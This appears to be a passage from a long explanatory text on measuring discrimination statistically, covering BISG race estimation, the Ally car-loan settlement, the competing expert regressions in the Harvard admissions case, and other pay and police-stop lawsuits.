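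| Outcomes differ by race. | Yes, by 18 points. |
| Its use causes that difference. | Partly: it accounts for 12 of the 18 points. |
| The model uses it because it predicts race. | The table can't show this. |

The first two claims are too weak to establish discrimination. In Tschantz's example, the result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant is associated with race and affects a prediction of sickle-cell anaemia. It would be odd to call the result a proxy for race, since the gene is much more closely connected to the disease than race is. How well a variable predicts race also depends on the population. A variable could be unrelated to race across Georgia but strongly related to it in Atlanta.

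To check the last claim, an auditor could retrain the model with race as an extra input. If the weight on the postcode falls, the postcode may have been a proxy for race. Tschantz warns that this test can mislead. When two inputs are equally useful, some algorithms split the weight evenly between them, so adding either one would make the other look like its proxy.

A lender's reason for using postcodes now matters more in US credit law, because a federal rule has excluded disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act since July 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had already shifted to looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender who chose postcodes because they track race would still be at risk, while one whose algorithm chose them because they predict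 default would be much safer, even though applicants might get the same decisions.

### Whether race can be separated from everything else

Adjusting for postcode assumes that a person's race is separate from their postcode. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann disputes this in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that race is a social position made up partly of people's schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by institutions. On this view, an analyst who holds all of these fixed to isolate the effect of race has removed much of what race is.

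In *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex help make it the social status it is. A causal diagram of the Berkeley admissions example, by contrast, assumes that an analyst could change one arrow, such as the one from sex to department, without changing the rest of the system, including what sex means. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, no further data could isolate the effect of sex, because there is no separate effect to measure.

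James Greiner and Donald Rubin had offered a way around part of this problem in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). They ask how a decision-maker would have responded to the same application if they had perceived the applicant as a different race, which doesn't require imagining how the applicant's life would have differed. Researchers can also vary the perception themselves, for instance by changing the name on a résumé.

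Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies to perceptions too. A name signals race to an employer only through associations that may include class and schooling, so changing the name changes more than one of the employer's beliefs. Still, if an employer accepts an application under one name and rejects the same application under another, that is good evidence of unequal treatment, whatever race ultimately is.

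The reply is less useful for the lender's model, which doesn't perceive race. Perceived race therefore has no effect on its decisions, yet the 18-point gap remains. Anyone who objects to that gap needs a different argument, perhaps about how group B came to live in South. The view that race is a social position gives an auditor a reason to distrust the adjusted gap of zero, but the auditor must still decide how much of the 18-point gap is wrong.

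### Estimating race from a surname and an address

To calculate any of these gaps, an auditor must know each person's group. US mortgage lenders record race, but other lenders are generally prohibited from collecting it, as the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains. The CFPB therefore estimated race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

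The method starts from census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname, then updates them using the person's address. Bayes' rule gives

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race, surname) / P(area | surname).

Census tables don't show where people of each race and surname live, so the method replaces P(area | race, surname) with P(area | race). This assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and area are unrelated. The denominator is the same for every race, so an analyst can multiply the other two terms for each race and scale the products so they add up to 1.

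Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, ignoring other groups. Someone with that surname lives in an area that is home to six of every 100,000 Black Americans and two of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the area gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for white. The address therefore raises the probability that the person is Black from 40% to 2.4 / (2.4 + 1.2), or 67%.

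The assumption fails, for example, where many Black residents are recent immigrants whose surnames are rare among other Black Americans. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction by Greengard and Gelman that uses voter files showing how surnames and locations occur together.

Even perfectly accurate probabilities can produce the wrong gap. If 1,000 car buyers in one area each have a 60% chance of being Black, and 1,000 in another each have a 20% chance, then 800 of the buyers are Black and 1,200 are white. An analyst who assigns each person to the most likely group would label everyone in the first area Black and everyone in the second white, mislabeling 600 people.

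Suppose first that dealers add $300 to a Black buyer's loan and $200 to a white buyer's. The average charge is $260 in the first area and $220 in the second, so the analyst reports a gap of $40 when the true gap is $100. Now suppose dealers ignore race and charge everyone $300 in the first area and $200 in the second. The analyst reports a gap of $100, but the true gap is $42, because more Black buyers live in the expensive area.

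Using the probabilities directly avoids the labels but not the problem:

| Method | Charges depend on race | Charges depend on area |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | $100 | $42 |
| Assign the likeliest group | $40 | $100 |
| Weight each person by the probabilities | $17 | $42 |
| Regress the charge on the probability | $100 | $250 |

Weighting gives the right answer if race makes no difference to the charge once surname and area are known, while the regression requires that surname and area make no difference once race is known. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) makes a weaker assumption than the regression does, namely that within an area, a surname is related to the outcome only through race. Its method can then compare people in the same area whose surnames imply different probabilities of belonging to each race. This allows charges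 to vary by area, but it would fail if dealers reacted to the surname itself.

### The dispute over car loans

These errors became a public controversy after the CFPB and the Justice Department reached a settlement with Ally, a large car-loan company, in 2013. Car dealers could add a mark-up to the interest rate that Ally set. The government estimated that, compared with white borrowers, Black borrowers paid mark-ups 0.29 percentage points higher, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points higher, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 points higher. Ally agreed to pay an $18 million penalty and $80 million in compensation for about 235,000 borrowers.

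Craig (2016), in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, objected that Ally's data did not include borrowers' race. The CFPB therefore couldn't know which borrowers Ally had harmed, and would probably contact many outside the groups concerned. This is a strong objection to how the CFPB chose whom to compensate, but a weaker one to the estimated gap, because an analyst can estimate an average difference without knowing any individual's race.

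The two sides also cited different error rates. *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026), by the consultancy RATA Associates, reports that when the CFPB tested the method on people whose race it knew, adding up the probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%. Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane, in a 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, put the overestimate for Black applicants at 41%. When they labelled people as Black only if the probability was at least 80%, they identified fewer than a quarter of Black applicants.

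That last figure is a good reason to avoid an 80% cut-off, but the CFPB's analysts used the probabilities themselves. Their estimate has a more serious problem if mark-ups varied by area for reasons unrelated to a borrower's race, because a regression on the probabilities could then exaggerate the gap, as it does in the last column of the table.

The government did not adjust the mark-ups for creditworthiness, because Ally had already used it to set its own rate. Baines and Courchane argued for further controls, including location and the type of car, and concluded that these and errors in estimated race largely explained the gap. Location could be a legitimate control if dealers' costs differed between areas. But if dealers charged more in an area because Black buyers lived there, controlling for location would hide the discrimination. Better estimates of each buyer's race would not show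 which of these explained the differences between areas.

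## The Harvard admissions case: two economists, one dataset, opposite findings

In a lawsuit against Harvard College, both sides' experts worked from the same admissions file but reached opposite findings because they chose different specifications. About 92% of the applicants had reported their race, so the experts largely avoided having to estimate it, unlike the two sides in the dispute over car loans.

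Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes the use of race in admissions, sued Harvard in 2014, claiming among other things that it intentionally held Asian American applicants to a higher standard than white applicants. SFFA's expert was the economist Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, and Harvard's was the economist David Card of the University of California, Berkeley. Only about 5% of the Asian American applicants Arcidiacono studied were admitted, and he estimated that being Asian American lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about one percentage point. Card estimated the effect at 0.05 percentage points, which he could not distinguish from zero.

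### The shared data

The file covered six admission cycles, for students due to graduate between 2014 and 2019. *Rebuttal Expert Report of Peter S. Arcidiacono* reports usable records on 150,643 domestic applicants. Arcidiacono's first model had more than 200 control variables, including grades, test scores, family background and the ratings that Harvard's staff gave each applicant. Card made some small corrections to the data, and Arcidiacono accepted most of them.

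Harvard gave an advantage to recruited athletes, the children of alumni, the children of faculty and staff, and people on a dean's or director's list, such as those with ties to donors. This section calls everyone else ordinary applicants. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) reports that Harvard admitted 5.13% of Asian American ordinary applicants and 4.89% of white ones. The raw disparity therefore slightly favoured Asian Americans, and an auditor who checked only the impact ratio would have found nothing wrong.

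A penalty against Asian American applicants appears only after the analyst controls for academic record. White applicants outnumbered Asian American applicants by 42% overall, but the top tenth of the pool by grades and test scores had 7,225 Asian Americans and only 4,963 white applicants. In that top tenth, Harvard admitted 12.7% of the Asian Americans and 15.3% of the white applicants. This gap could reflect discrimination or the other qualities Harvard looks for, so the experts needed a model with many more controls.

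Both used a logit model, a form of regression for outcomes with only two values:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × (Asian American) + the effects of the controls.

Here *p* is an applicant's chance of admission, and a negative *b* means a penalty compared with white applicants who are otherwise alike. The same *b* changes some applicants' chances more than others'. In the main model of Arcidiacono and colleagues, *b* is −0.466 for men whom Harvard did not class as disadvantaged. Removing that penalty would raise a 25% chance of admission to about 35%, but a 1% chance only to about 1.6%. To get a single figure, the experts averaged these changes over Asian American applicants.

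Arcidiacono estimated an average effect of −1.02 percentage points. In *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*, Card (2018) estimated −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.14. Two standard errors either way gives a range from a penalty of 0.33 points to an advantage of 0.23. Arcidiacono's estimate is far outside that range, so chance doesn't explain the disagreement.

### How much each choice changed the estimate

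Arcidiacono and colleagues show what happens when they alter Card's model. The figures below are in percentage points and cover ordinary applicants only. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Change to the model | All years together | Each year separately, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Let the effect of disadvantage vary by race | −0.32* | −0.29 |
| Leave out parental occupation | −0.37* | −0.39* |
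| Leave out the personal rating | −0.65* | −0.56* |
| Make all three changes | −0.95* | −0.90* |

Whether to control for the personal rating, a score Harvard's staff gave for character, matters more than the other two choices combined. Modelling the years together or separately makes little difference.

Card worked in the other direction, starting from Arcidiacono's model. When he put athletes and the other favoured applicants back into the data, the estimated penalty fell by 20%. He then added the personal rating, parental occupation, intended career and interviews with admissions staff, and modelled each year separately. Together these changes removed 92% of the estimated penalty.

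The two sets of calculations are compatible, and each expert could present his own result as robust because he mostly tested variations of his own model. When Card adjusted for Arcidiacono's objections one at a time, his estimate stayed statistically insignificant, but most of these checks kept the personal rating as Harvard had recorded it. Arcidiacono called Card's finding fragile because a single change could make the penalty significant, but he had already removed the favoured applicants from the data.

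The asterisks also exaggerate the differences. An estimate of −0.32 has one, but an almost equal estimate of −0.29 does not.

### Whether the personal rating was tainted

The personal rating covered qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. Harvard instructed its readers to give a 1 for "outstanding" qualities, a 2 for "very strong" and a 3 for "generally positive". Among ordinary applicants, 17.7% of Asian Americans received a 2 or better, compared with 21.3% of white applicants. The rating was closely tied to the admissions decision, since 84% of admitted white applicants had a 2 or better, compared with 18% of rejected white applicants.

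The experts agreed that a model should not control for a rating that race influenced. Harvard let application readers consider race when giving each applicant an overall rating, so Card left that rating out of his model, as Arcidiacono pointed out. They disagreed about whether race had also influenced the personal rating. If it had, the personal rating was a mediator, and controlling for it would cause included-variable bias.

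Arcidiacono tested this with a second regression that had the personal rating as its outcome. According to a later paper by Arcidiacono and colleagues, the share of Asian Americans with a personal rating of 2 or better would have risen from 17.8% to 21.6% if readers had treated them like white applicants. Asian Americans were also slightly stronger than white applicants on the other recorded characteristics that predicted a good personal rating. Arcidiacono and his colleagues therefore thought it unlikely that Asian Americans were much weaker on characteristics the file didn't record.

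They also compared the personal rating with the overall rating, where Harvard acknowledged using race. In the top academic tenth, 47% of Black applicants, 34% of Hispanic applicants, 30% of white applicants and 22% of Asian American applicants had a personal rating of 2 or better, and the four groups come in the same order on the overall rating. Alumni who interviewed applicants in person gave a personal rating of 2 or better to about half of Asian American applicants and about half of white applicants, although a smaller penalty for Asian Americans appears in these ratings too after adding controls. Shortly before the trial, Harvard changed its instructions to tell readers not to consider race in the personal rating.

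Card replied that the second regression lacked much of what admissions officers had seen. The officers testified that they relied on applicants' essays, but the dataset had no score for essays. It also reduced each letter of recommendation to one number that mixed academic and personal praise. The unexplained gap in personal ratings could therefore be omitted-variable bias.

Card also accused Arcidiacono of reading similar evidence in opposite ways. When Asian Americans received higher academic and extracurricular ratings than the controls could explain, Arcidiacono attributed the gap to strengths missing from the data, but when they received lower personal ratings than the controls could explain, he called it bias. Arcidiacono answered that Asian Americans were strong on the recorded predictors of all three ratings, so only the personal rating went against the pattern. The distinction is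 reasonable, but it assumes that people with good grades, activities and references also tend to write essays that show good character.

Card had some evidence against that assumption. When Arcidiacono added controls for schools, neighbourhoods, references and alumni interviews to his regression, the coefficient for the gap in personal ratings shrank by nearly 30%, from −0.547 to −0.391. Card argued that essays would probably shrink it further. Arcidiacono replied that the full set of controls left the gap about as large as with no controls, so the result depended on the order in which an analyst added them.

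Card also combined the ratings for teachers' letters, counsellors' letters and alumni interviews. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, 42% of white applicants and 38% of Asian Americans had strong combined scores. But Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2020) point out in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, an earlier version of the paper, that Harvard's own staff rated the letters. They found signs of a smaller penalty in those ratings too, though they kept them as controls. Card was therefore defending one possibly biased rating partly with others that might also be biased. His comparison also included the favoured applicants, who were disproportionately white.

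In another test, Card replaced the personal, academic and extracurricular ratings with the ratings that Arcidiacono's regressions would predict if race had no effect. He still found no significant penalty. However, this also removed the unexplained advantage that Asian Americans had in the academic and extracurricular ratings. If that advantage reflected real achievements, the test wrongly counted it as favorable treatment by Harvard and so understated any penalty.

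Most of this evidence suggests that the personal rating was at least partly biased, but it doesn't show by how much. The estimates with and without the rating give a rough range for the penalty. In Arcidiacono's model, the penalty is 0.54 points with the rating and 1.02 without it, and in Card's year-by-year model for ordinary applicants, the figures are 0.18 and 0.56. If bias caused half of the gap in ratings, the penalty would be near the middle of each range. Narrowing these ranges would have required new evidence, such as blind scoring of the same essays and letters.

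### Whether to include athletes and the children of alumni

Favoured applicants were few but had a large advantage. Harvard admitted about a third of white applicants who were children of alumni or staff or were on the dean's list, compared with about 5% of ordinary white applicants. More than 97% of Asian American applicants were ordinary applicants.

Card included every applicant because the same committee filled the same class from a single pool. Athletes and alumni's children still had to compete on other qualities, so their results helped to show how Harvard weighed those qualities. Arcidiacono left out these favoured applicants because Harvard appeared to weigh the qualities differently for them. He and his colleagues found that academic and extracurricular ratings counted for less among favoured applicants, so a model that gives everyone the same weights would misjudge what ordinary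 applicants needed.

Competition for the same places is a weak reason to insist on a single model. Both experts left out foreign applicants, who took more than a tenth of the places, and Card didn't argue that this biased the results. A model of ordinary applicants can reflect the competition through a higher bar for admission.

Card's warning about data mining is stronger. Even if a college doesn't discriminate, an analyst will find by chance that Asian Americans do unexpectedly well in some subgroups and badly in others. If the analyst drops the subgroups where they do well, the remaining data will show a penalty. Card estimated that Asian American children of alumni were about three percentage points more likely to get in than similar white ones, so leaving out children of alumni removed a group that counted against SFFA's claim.

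Arcidiacono focused on a sample without favoured applicants in his first report, before he argued in his rebuttal that Harvard did not penalise them. That makes the charge less convincing, though readers of an expert report can't know what its author tried beforehand. The choice also made only a modest difference, since adding all the favoured applicants except athletes to his model reduced the penalty for ordinary Asian American applicants from about 1.0 to 0.9 points.

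The experts had a similar argument about women and Californians, who together made up 64% of Asian American applicants. In Card's model, the estimated effect of being Asian American was slightly positive for both groups, though not significant. He thought a college biased against Asian Americans would be unlikely to treat most of them fairly. Arcidiacono objected that Card had used the same disputed controls and hadn't tested whether these groups differed significantly from the rest. Arcidiacono's own later model also gives a smaller penalty for women, with a coefficient about half that for men. This is consistent with bias mainly against men, but also with Card's view that the gaps reflect differences missing from the data.

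### Pooling the years

Arcidiacono analysed all six years in one model. Card thought this unrealistic because applicants for the class of 2019 did not compete with applicants for the class of 2014, and because Harvard's priorities could change as its applicants changed. Arcidiacono let the effects of some variables, such as intended major, vary by year, but he saw no reason to think that Harvard valued grades or test scores differently from year to year.

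Arcidiacono also objected that splitting the data by year made discrimination harder to detect. He compared Card's approach to that of a law firm that promotes too few women over six years and then insists on testing each year separately. Card avoided most of this problem by averaging the six yearly results, which gave a standard error of 0.14 points, slightly smaller than the 0.15 from Arcidiacono's pooled model.

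The objection does apply to Card's results for individual years. He emphasised that none of the six was statistically significant in his preferred model. But if the years are about equally informative, the standard error for each is roughly 0.34 points (0.14 × √6). A half-point penalty would therefore usually go undetected, which makes the six insignificant results weaker evidence of fairness than they may seem.

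Both men also tried leaving out a year. Card discounted one significant result partly because it disappeared without 2018. Arcidiacono called that arbitrary, but he also reported averages without 2019, the only year in which most versions of the model showed an advantage for Asian Americans. He had a reason to single out 2019, the only admission cycle after SFFA sued, because Harvard may have changed its behaviour in response. But one unusual year out of six could easily be due to chance.

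### Parental occupation and intended career

Card controlled for the parents' occupations and the applicant's intended career, while Arcidiacono left both out. SFFA alleged disparate treatment, so any neutral factor that Harvard used was a legitimate control. The experts therefore argued about whether Harvard used these factors and how well it had recorded them.

Card noted that parental occupation appeared on the sheets admissions officers used in committee. On its own, it also predicted admission better than having a fee waiver, applying for financial aid or being classed as disadvantaged, partly because it has 24 categories while each of the others is a yes or no. Arcidiacono and colleagues found that Harvard's written guidelines for readers never discussed parental occupation. In their view, it mattered mainly as a sign of disadvantage, which their model already included.

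The occupation records were erratic. The number of unemployed fathers fell from 1,300 in the class of 2017 to five in the class of 2018. The number of applicants planning a career in medicine went from 5,863 to three and then back to 5,977. Card explained that Harvard had changed its occupation codes. He argued that using a separate model for each year handles the new labels, and he got the same result after grouping the unstable occupations together. But if Harvard didn't record a distinction in a given year, no model can recover it.

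Card also accused Arcidiacono of applying the standard selectively. Arcidiacono kept the variable for disadvantaged status even though the share of applicants whom Harvard classed as disadvantaged jumped from 9.9% to 17.8% in 2019. Card pointed out that keeping this variable made the penalty larger, while including parental occupation made the penalty smaller. When Arcidiacono added parental occupation and intended career to his model, the penalty fell from 1.02 to 0.75 points and remained significant. Neither expert had a decisive argument here, so an auditor could reasonably report both figures.

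### How disadvantage hid part of the penalty

Harvard gave an advantage to applicants from poor backgrounds. According to Arcidiacono, this advantage was large for white and Asian American applicants and smaller for Hispanic applicants, and there was none for Black applicants. His model included an interaction, an extra term that let the effect of being disadvantaged vary by race, as the one in the two-job example let the gap vary by job. Card's model used one effect for everyone.

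A single effect for disadvantaged status is an average across racial groups, so it understates the advantage for white and Asian American applicants. The error affects Asian Americans more, because Harvard classed about 10.9% of ordinary Asian American applicants as disadvantaged, compared with 6.4% of white applicants. If the average understates the advantage by two percentage points, the model's predicted admission rate for Asian Americans would be about 0.09 points too low relative to white applicants (0.045 × 2), which would hide that much of any penalty. This is close to the change of 0.10 points in the table.

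Card argued that analysts could add hundreds of interaction terms and should have a clear reason for each. He thought the one between race and disadvantage was unnecessary because disadvantage had a similar effect for white and Asian American applicants. That would be a good argument if the data contained only those two groups. When Arcidiacono removed everyone else and used Card's single effect for disadvantage, he found a penalty of 0.34 points, almost the same as the 0.32 points he got from all the groups with the interaction. Arcidiacono had the better argument on this choice, but the correction is small. When Card added the interaction to his preferred model, his estimate became slightly more negative but remained statistically insignificant.

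### The later paper and the rival briefs

The 2022 paper by Arcidiacono and colleagues presents the plaintiffs' analysis to other economists. Its main finding is that Harvard would admit ordinary Asian American applicants at a 19% higher rate if it treated them as white applicants. Controlling for the personal rating as well cuts this penalty by less than half, and removing the rest would raise their admission rate by about 10%.

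The paper discloses that Arcidiacono was SFFA's expert witness and that his co-author Josh Kinsler was a consultant for SFFA, which did not fund the research. The paper is therefore a fuller statement of one side's case rather than an independent check. The researchers no longer had access to the applicants' records, so they worked from documents made public in the lawsuit and couldn't run new models on the original data.

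They argue that omitted factors are unlikely to overturn the result because their model predicts admissions unusually well. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.56, compared with about 0.2 in a well-known earlier study of elite colleges. But many decisions were easy to predict, since the weaker half of Asian American applicants had a 0.04% chance of admission. The researchers estimate that the model could correctly identify about 64% of admitted applicants. A good fit also can't show whether a control variable itself reflects bias.

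Harvard's research office had found a significant penalty in models that included both the personal rating and the favoured applicants. This finding is useful evidence because the office wasn't working for SFFA. Card gave it little weight because the office had called its work preliminary and said it lacked information on essays and family circumstances.

Two groups of economists also filed briefs with the court. Michael Keane's group supported Arcidiacono, and Susan Dynarski's group, which included two Nobel laureates, supported Card:

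| Disputed choice | Keane's group | Dynarski's group |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Leave it out | Include it |
| Athletes and other favoured applicants | Leave them out | Include them |
| Effect of disadvantage | Let it vary by race | Use one effect for everyone |

Dynarski's group argued that analysts can't measure how Harvard treated ordinary applicants unless they include the people those applicants competed against. The group also saw no theoretical basis for letting the effect of disadvantage vary by race. Arcidiacono and colleagues suggest that some of these economists may have wanted to protect racial preferences in admissions. That is speculation, and a critic could just as easily question the motives of anyone who worked for SFFA. The briefs do show that the two hired experts weren't the only economists who disagreed.

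### What the courts decided

Judge Allison Burroughs heard the case without a jury in 2018 and ruled for Harvard in 2019. She considered it reasonable to model admissions with or without the personal rating, and looked at both models. She preferred Card's approach on most other modelling choices. She accepted that Asian Americans had lower personal ratings than the recorded data could explain, but SFFA did not persuade her that intentional discrimination was the reason. She thought letters from teachers and counsellors might account for part of the gap.

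She also relied on evidence from outside the regressions. She believed the admissions officers who testified that they did not discriminate, and SFFA had not produced an individual application that showed discrimination. This evidence was relevant because SFFA had to prove intent, but it is less informative about a small average penalty, which could be invisible in any one file and to the people responsible for it.

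A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020. Appeals judges overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only when they are clearly wrong, so the court could accept Burroughs's conclusions as reasonable on the evidence without deciding which economist had the better model.

In June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and ended most race-conscious college admissions. It left open whether military academies could consider race, and SFFA later sued the Naval Academy. The majority objected to Harvard's open use of race, which it said lacked measurable goals and a clear end point, relied on stereotypes and disadvantaged some applicants. The decision did not depend on whether Arcidiacono or Card was right.

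The majority cited a lower-court finding that Harvard's consideration of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by about 11%. That figure compares Harvard's actual classes with the classes it would have admitted without considering race, so it includes the effect of preferences for Black and Hispanic applicants. The experts, by contrast, disputed whether Harvard treated Asian Americans worse than similar white applicants. SFFA's victory therefore didn't vindicate Arcidiacono's model, and the Court didn't say whether the personal rating was a proper control.

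### Lessons for audits of software

People made the decisions at Harvard, but an auditor of hiring software could face the same choices. Suppose a tool ranks applicants partly on interviewers' scores for "culture fit". The auditor would have to decide whether to control for those scores, as Card would, or leave them out, as Arcidiacono would. Access to the full dataset wouldn't settle the question, since the two economists had it in the Harvard case and their estimates still differed by a factor of 20.

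Most employers would also have far less data. With a tenth as many applicants and similar admission rates, Card's standard error would be about three times as large, or 0.44 points. Even Arcidiacono's one-point penalty would then be barely significant.

We can't infer from this case how often an audit's finding depends on the choice of control variables. Parties are more likely to go to trial when the evidence is disputed, and each side picks an expert whose analysis helps it. Audits in which every reasonable specification gives the same answer rarely lead to famous lawsuits.

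A software auditor may also be able to run a test that the experts in the Harvard case could not. Arcidiacono and colleagues explain that researchers couldn't realistically send Harvard invented applicants, complete with essays, references and interviews. An auditor with access to a hiring tool can submit the same application twice and change only the name. That would show whether the tool responds to the name, and the auditor wouldn't have to choose controls. It would not show whether the interviewers had marked some groups down, because the culture-fit score would be the same in both versions.

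## Other court cases and the rules judges applied

In the Harvard case, the judge considered models both with and without the disputed personal rating. Judges in other cases have usually had to accept or reject a single comparison. The five disputes described here concern pay, police stops and admissions, and in each a judge rather than a jury weighed the experts' models.

### Academic rank and faculty pay

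In 1972, Swarthmore College declined to reappoint Barbara Presseisen, an assistant professor of education. She sued on behalf of women on the faculty, alleging among other things that the college deliberately paid them less than men. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania decided the case, *Presseisen v. Swarthmore College*, in 1977. The pay claim depended largely on whether to compare men and women of the same academic rank.

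The women's expert, John deCani of the University of Pennsylvania, controlled for age, degree, years since the highest degree, years at the college and academic division, but not rank. He found a significant pay gap in each of five years. Chance alone would produce gaps that large about 1% of the time in the first three years and 0.1% of the time in the last two. The college's expert, Gudmund Iversen, controlled for rank and years in rank. He found no measurable gap in 1971 and gaps of $153 to $340 a year from 1972 to 1976, none close to significant.

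DeCani left out rank because he believed that women waited longer for promotion, which would make rank a tainted variable. The college agreed that its own comparison depended on whether it promoted men and women equally. Judge Bechtle therefore looked at promotions first. He found no significant difference in how long men and women waited, so he concluded that the college did not discriminate in promotion and ruled that rank belonged in the model.

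This reasoning relied heavily on data from very few people. Iversen's study of promotions had left out 47 people, only four of whom were women. Among the people he included, women waited 4.5 years on average for their first promotion and men 4.6 years. When deCani put the excluded people back, the averages were 6.3 years for women and 5.4 for men. Adding about four women raised the women's average by nearly two years, so Iversen's study can't have included many women. It could easily have missed a real delay of a year, so the lack of a significant difference was weak evidence that promotion was fair. The judge was also troubled that the college had hired no woman directly as an associate or full professor since 1966, which is another way rank could have been tainted.

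Iversen also testified that the gap vanished when he reworked deCani's model to let pay rise at different rates in different divisions and to separate junior from senior appointments. The judge stressed that the women never answered this testimony. But the junior appointments were instructors and assistant professors, and the senior ones were associate and full professors, so the reworked model brought back a rough version of rank.

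The judge wrote that the two sides' experts had "destroyed each other" and left him with nothing. This favoured the college because the women had the burden of proof. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 1978.

### Missing variables in a pay regression

The North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service, which advised farmers and households, ran separate white and Black branches until 1965 and paid its Black employees less. Some of the pay gap remained after the branches merged. In the lawsuit, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the federal government's expert controlled for education, tenure and job title. He found that Black employees earned $331 a year less than similar white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. By 1981 the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

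An official of the service had testified that those three factors and job performance determined pay. The lower courts still rejected the regressions, mainly because the regressions didn't account for counties giving different pay increases. The appeals court thought a proper regression should include every measurable variable that might affect salaries.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that leaving out a variable normally makes a regression less convincing but not inadmissible. The employees only had to show that discrimination was more likely than not, and a regression that accounted for the major factors could help them do so.

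Leaving out the counties may have made little difference. The government presented evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed little to salaries. If so, the group difference in the omitted-variable formula was close to zero, and so was the error, however much pay varied between counties.

The service's own expert found a gap of $384 for 1975 with a model much like the government's. When he added "quartile rank", a ranking that the service used in setting pay, the gap grew to $475. The formula implies that Black employees' rankings were worth about $91 a year more than those of otherwise similar white employees. When an employer objects that a regression left out a variable, the omission may therefore have made the measured gap smaller.

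The Court also ruled that the service could not leave in place pay gaps from before 1972, when Title VII began to cover public employers. In an audit, this means an employer can't justify a lower salary now by pointing to an earlier salary set by discrimination. The justices thought the employees had a strong case but sent it back to the appeals court to decide.

### Job assignment at Oracle

In *Bazemore*, both sides compared people with the same job title. But controlling for the job can hide steering, as in the two-job example. This problem arose in a 2017 case against the software company Oracle, brought by the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), a Labor Department agency that polices federal contractors.

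The agency accused Oracle of underpaying women in three broad job functions at its California headquarters, and Asian and Black employees in one of those functions, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Loses Oracle Case At Trial* (2020). It also accused Oracle of steering women when assigning jobs. The agency's original complaint relied on regressions that controlled for job title, according to the law firm Seyfarth. At the hearing, the agency's expert, Janice Madden, compared people in broader groups.

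Richard Clark, an administrative law judge, rejected Madden's analysis and dismissed the case in September 2020. Grundy, Mantoan and colleagues (2025) quote his findings at length in *Expert Witness Considerations in Equal Employment Opportunity (EEO) Class and Representative Actions*. He thought Madden had measured education and experience only roughly and had failed to compare people who did similar work. He also found little evidence of steering apart from the statistics. He thought the job a person had applied for mattered most, and her analysis didn't account for it.

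Grundy and her co-authors are lawyers at Orrick, the firm that represented Oracle (Orrick, 2020). But the losing side, the U.S. Department of Labor, described the ruling in similar terms. In the department's *Statement by OFCCP Director Craig Leen Regarding Updates Between OFCCP and Oracle* (2020), Leen said the judge had relied heavily on witness credibility and the lack of qualitative evidence. The department did not appeal.

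An employer can also influence which jobs people apply for. But the OFCCP needed evidence that Oracle had done so, and a pay regression can't provide it.

In a private lawsuit against Oracle, women took the opposite approach and compared men and women with the same job code. A California judge let them sue as a class in 2020 but reversed that decision in 2022, partly because managers could testify about influences on pay that a statistical model couldn't capture. The parties agreed to settle for $25 million during the women's appeal, so no appeals court ruled on whether people with the same job code did similar work.

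### The right benchmark for police stops

An analyst studying pay can start with a list of employees, but there is no list of people the police could have stopped. An analyst studying police stops therefore has to choose a benchmark, the population that the people stopped should resemble if officers ignore race. This choice can change the result as much as any control variable.

*Floyd v. City of New York*, decided in 2013 by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, covered 4.4 million police stops between January 2004 and June 2012, including those that Jung and colleagues later studied. The plaintiffs also challenged the decision to stop people, which that study did not examine. Black people accounted for 52% of the stops and 23% of the city's residents, while white people accounted for 10% of the stops and 33% of residents. Police therefore made about seven and a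 half times as many stops per Black resident as per white resident.

The plaintiffs' expert, Jeffrey Fagan, used a benchmark that combined an area's population with its crime rate, since the police send more officers to areas with more crime. He found that police made more stops in areas with more Black and Hispanic residents, even after accounting for crime. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Floyd Transcript* (2013), he illustrated this by comparing a neighbourhood that was 55% Black with one that was 15% Black, and put the difference in stops at about 43%. He also found that, within an area, police were more likely to stop Black and Hispanic people than white people. The City's expert, Purtell, objected that an average effect can't be applied to individual cases. That is true, but the plaintiffs were trying to prove a citywide pattern.

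The City's experts compared the racial make-up of the people stopped with that of known crime suspects. The two closely matched, so by this benchmark there was little or no disparity. Smith (2011) responded to Fagan's claims in a report for the City, and he defended the benchmark at trial.

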